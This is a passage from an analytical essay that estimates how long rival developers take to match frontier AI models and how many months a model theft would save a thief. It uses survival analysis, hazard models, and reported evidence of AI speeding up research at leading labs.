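The figure for Mythos Preview understates how long Anthropic kept that level of ability from the public. In April, Anthropic launched the model only for partners in its security programme, Project Glasswing. The public got a comparable model, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June, 15 weeks after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview. scaling01 puts Mythos Preview at 161 on the ECI and Fable 5 at 160, and suspects that Fable 5 is a smaller model distilled from Mythos Preview. However, the staff may have had a different version in February.

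Followers cannot distil an unreleased model, because they cannot collect its answers through a customer account. Epoch AI's Anson Ho pointed out in April 2026 that leaders could hold followers back by keeping their most powerful models for themselves or for selected customers.

A thief who takes a model before its release saves the months until release as well as the lag after it. If the leader never releases the model, nobody knows how long rivals would take to match it, because every lag measured so far is for a model that outsiders could eventually use. Rivals might still reach the same level through their own research and what they learn from weaker models on sale.

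In *America First*, the newsletter writer mtslive suggests that if Chinese progress depends on public American models, American companies could slow everyone else by releasing less while continuing their own research in private. mtslive admits that this is speculation and proposes testing it by measuring what share of each non-American release derives from the public abilities of American models. The larger that share, the longer a would-be thief who didn't steal a secret model would have to wait for an equally good one.

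Secret models also make followers look closer than they are. The forum exchange *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* begins with the claim that the gap is under two months. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 54 on an Artificial Analysis index, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, scored 53. A reply argued that Anthropic already had Mythos in February and that Moonshot had probably released Kimi K2.6 within a couple of weeks of finishing it, so the true gap was about six months.

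scaling01 gives a similar explanation for Kimi K3's apparent success in July. American companies were probably holding back stronger models because the legal position on releasing them was uncertain. scaling01 presumed that Anthropic had already finished training Fable 5.1, which it released about six weeks later.

### The first follower is not the thief

Most published lags measure the time until anyone in a group first matches a model, which is too short an estimate for a laboratory that would have to build its own. Google matched GPT-5 in 3.4 months and Moonshot took 8.4, so using Google's lag for Moonshot would give an estimate five months too short.

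Forecasts for single companies can conflict with the forecast for Chinese models as a group. scaling01 drew a line through each company's past scores and projected that Moonshot would match Mythos Preview 8.6 months after its launch (90% range 7.1 to 10.6) and Z.ai after 8.8 months (6.6 to 12.5). A line through the best Chinese models together gives 11 months, even though the first Chinese match cannot come later than Moonshot's. The choice of scores therefore changes the forecast by more than two months.

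Past lags for open-weight models would also underestimate future lags if developers stopped publishing their best models. Anthropic wrote in May that Chinese developers seemed to be moving toward this, although Moonshot has since published both Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Counting the models that nobody has matched

A simple average of past lags is too short because it leaves out models that rivals haven't matched yet. Medical researchers have the same problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive. They use survival analysis, which counts each patient for as long as the researchers could follow them.

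The central quantity is the hazard, the chance that a match comes at a given time if none has come before:

hazard at time t = models matched at t ÷ models still unmatched just before t

The share of models still unmatched after time t is then

S(t) = (1 − first hazard) × (1 − second hazard) × …

with one factor for each time up to t at which a match occurred. This is the Kaplan–Meier estimate. The table applies it to five consecutive models from Epoch AI's trend line, as things stood on 1 September 2026:

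| Months since release | Model | Matched by an open-weight model? | Unmatched just before | Hazard | Share still unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7 | GPT-5.3 Codex | yes | 5 | 1/5 | 80% |
| 5.9 | GPT-5.4 Pro | not yet | 4 | – | 80% |
| 6.0 | GPT-5 Pro | yes | 3 | 1/3 | 53% |
| 7.5 | GPT-5.2 Pro | yes | 2 | 1/2 | 27% |
| 8.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | yes | 1 | 1 | 0% |

GPT-5.4 Pro counts as unmatched for 5.9 months and then leaves the calculation, because on 1 September nobody knew how much longer its lead would last. The median wait is 7.5 months, the point at which the share of models still unmatched falls below half. The median of the four completed waits alone is 6.8 months, so leaving out GPT-5.4 Pro makes followers look about three weeks faster than they were.

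The error can be much larger. On 30 June, four weeks before Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, only GPT-5 Pro had a match, so the simple average was 6.0 months. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro had already gone unmatched for longer than that. A survival analysis that day would have given a two-thirds chance that a model would still be unmatched after six months. It would have given no median, because the estimated chance of remaining unmatched had not yet fallen to half.

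The sample has only five models, and they are not independent. Kimi K3 matched three of them on the same day and GLM-5.1 matched one more, so all the matches in the table come from two releases. The method also assumes that GPT-5.4 Pro is no harder to match than models that had already gone unmatched for as long. If it is harder, 7.5 months is still too short.

### Adding up the routes to a substitute

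Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, uses a hazard to study whether developers should publish their weights. The paper asks how long different groups would take to get an adequate substitute for a model that its developer withholds. Each group has a constant hazard λ, so

chance of having a substitute by time t = 1 − e^(−λt)

average wait = 1 ÷ λ

In Commey's main example, λ is 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for ordinary defenders. Attackers would wait an average of 12.6 months for a substitute and defenders 17.1 months. After a year, 61% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would have one. With these numbers, withholding the model delays defenders more than the attackers it is meant to stop.

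A group can get its substitute by several routes, including its own development, theft, leaks, distillation and rivals' releases. It takes whichever comes first. If the routes are independent, their hazards simply add up:

λ = λ_own + λ_theft + λ_leak + λ_distillation + λ_rivals

An analyst who knew the separate hazards could work out the baseline by subtracting theft's hazard from the total. If theft contributed 0.20 of the attackers' 0.95, the remaining routes would have a hazard of 0.75, and the average wait would rise from 12.6 to 16 months. But nobody has measured the separate hazards, and Commey describes these values as illustrative.

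A constant hazard also fits the record of frontier models badly. The five models above went unmatched for a total of 33.3 months, with four matches, which gives a hazard of 0.12 a month. If that hazard were constant, followers would match 30% of frontier models within three months. But the quickest match took 3.8 months among the ten models that open-weight developers had passed by September 2026. Developers need months to train a model, so the hazard starts near zero and rises later.

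Commey also assumes that no single event affects several routes at once, but the November chip rule makes both distillation and independent development harder for the same companies.

Observed lags could overstate how long a state would take to catch up without a theft. In Commey's model, groups that value a capability more put more effort into getting it and so find a substitute sooner. A state that fails to steal a model it badly wants would presumably try harder by other means, and might catch up faster than followers have in the past.

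### What if AI speeds up the leaders' research?

Past lags come from a period when people did most AI research. For 11 weeks from August to October 2026, METR studied whether AI was now speeding up this research at Anthropic, drawing on internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

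Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured mainly by Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

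Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compares this with a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic calls acceleration dramatic when progress is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR also saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

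The evidence has large gaps. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence METR found most informative, because METR had to remove it. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers.

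Before METR's report, JS Denain of Epoch AI told Lambert that the figures OpenAI and Anthropic had published were not very strong evidence that AI research would soon accelerate by itself (*Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*, 2026). The most striking figure was that OpenAI researchers' spending on the coding tool Codex had doubled every month. Denain thought this suggested the researchers found Codex valuable, but noted that some of them might have switched from ChatGPT.

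Faster research at the leading companies lengthens the time to match only if followers do not speed up as well. Suppose a follower is 8 ECI points behind today and both sides gain 14 points a year. The table shows where it would be a year from now under different assumptions, and how long it would then take to match the leader's newest model:

| Leader's gain per year | Follower's gain per year | Gap after a year | Time to match |
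|---|---|---|---|
| 14 points | 14 points | 8 points | 6.9 months |
| 19.6 points (1.4 times) | 14 points | 13.6 points | 11.7 months |
| 28 points (twice) | 14 points | 22 points | 18.9 months |
| 28 points | 28 points | 8 points | 3.4 months |

Today's lags are much too short as a baseline for next year's models if only the leader speeds up, and too long if the follower speeds up equally and the gap in points stays the same.

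There are good reasons to expect the leaders to gain more. Parrack (2026) estimates in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has nine times as much AI computing power as China. As AI improves, a country can turn more of its computing power into research by running more AI researchers and experiments at once. Ho also expects leaders to benefit most, though in April he thought the gains were not yet "game-changing". In China, TMTPost's *美国大模型为何再度领先？* argues that self-improving AI changes how catching up works, and that China needs a self-sufficient research system.

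But followers can use AI for research too. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of using American models for this purpose, and scaling01 found that Kimi K3 matched Fable 5 at writing the low-level chip code that makes experiments run faster. In July, scaling01 calculated that Z.ai's best ECI scores were rising by 16.2 points a year and Moonshot's by 13.8, compared with 14.3 for OpenAI and 18.1 for Anthropic, excluding Mythos Preview. By that measure, the Chinese companies were keeping up with OpenAI but falling behind Anthropic.

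### Choosing a baseline

These problems do not make past lags useless, but an analyst has to settle four things before using one: who the thief is, which capability it wants, what access followers will have, and when the leader will release the model. The table works through one case, a theft two months before release:

| Choice | Example | Months from theft to an equal model |
|---|---|---|
| Thief and capability | A state with few chips wants general ability and would otherwise wait for open weights, which have recently taken 6 to 8 months from release | 8–10 |
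| Access | Followers can still distil but lose their rented foreign chips, which adds up to three months | 8–13 |
| Release | The leader releases the model on schedule, and Chinese developers keep publishing theirs | 8–13 |

If set-up takes a month, the theft saves 7 to 12 months. That range depends on who the thief is and what they want the model for. If the thief were Moonshot, the analyst would start from the 8.2 to 8.4 months Moonshot took to match Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5. If the thief wanted a model for hacking, the analyst would need to know when followers could do the same kind of hacking. Commey notes that a model can be an adequate substitute for finding software flaws but not for breaking into a network by itself.

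For a model due in a year, rivals could take anywhere from about 3 to 19 months after release to match it, and that range reflects only the uncertainty about AI-driven research. If the leader might never release the model, an analyst can still defend the lower end of the range, but past lags provide no basis for an upper limit.
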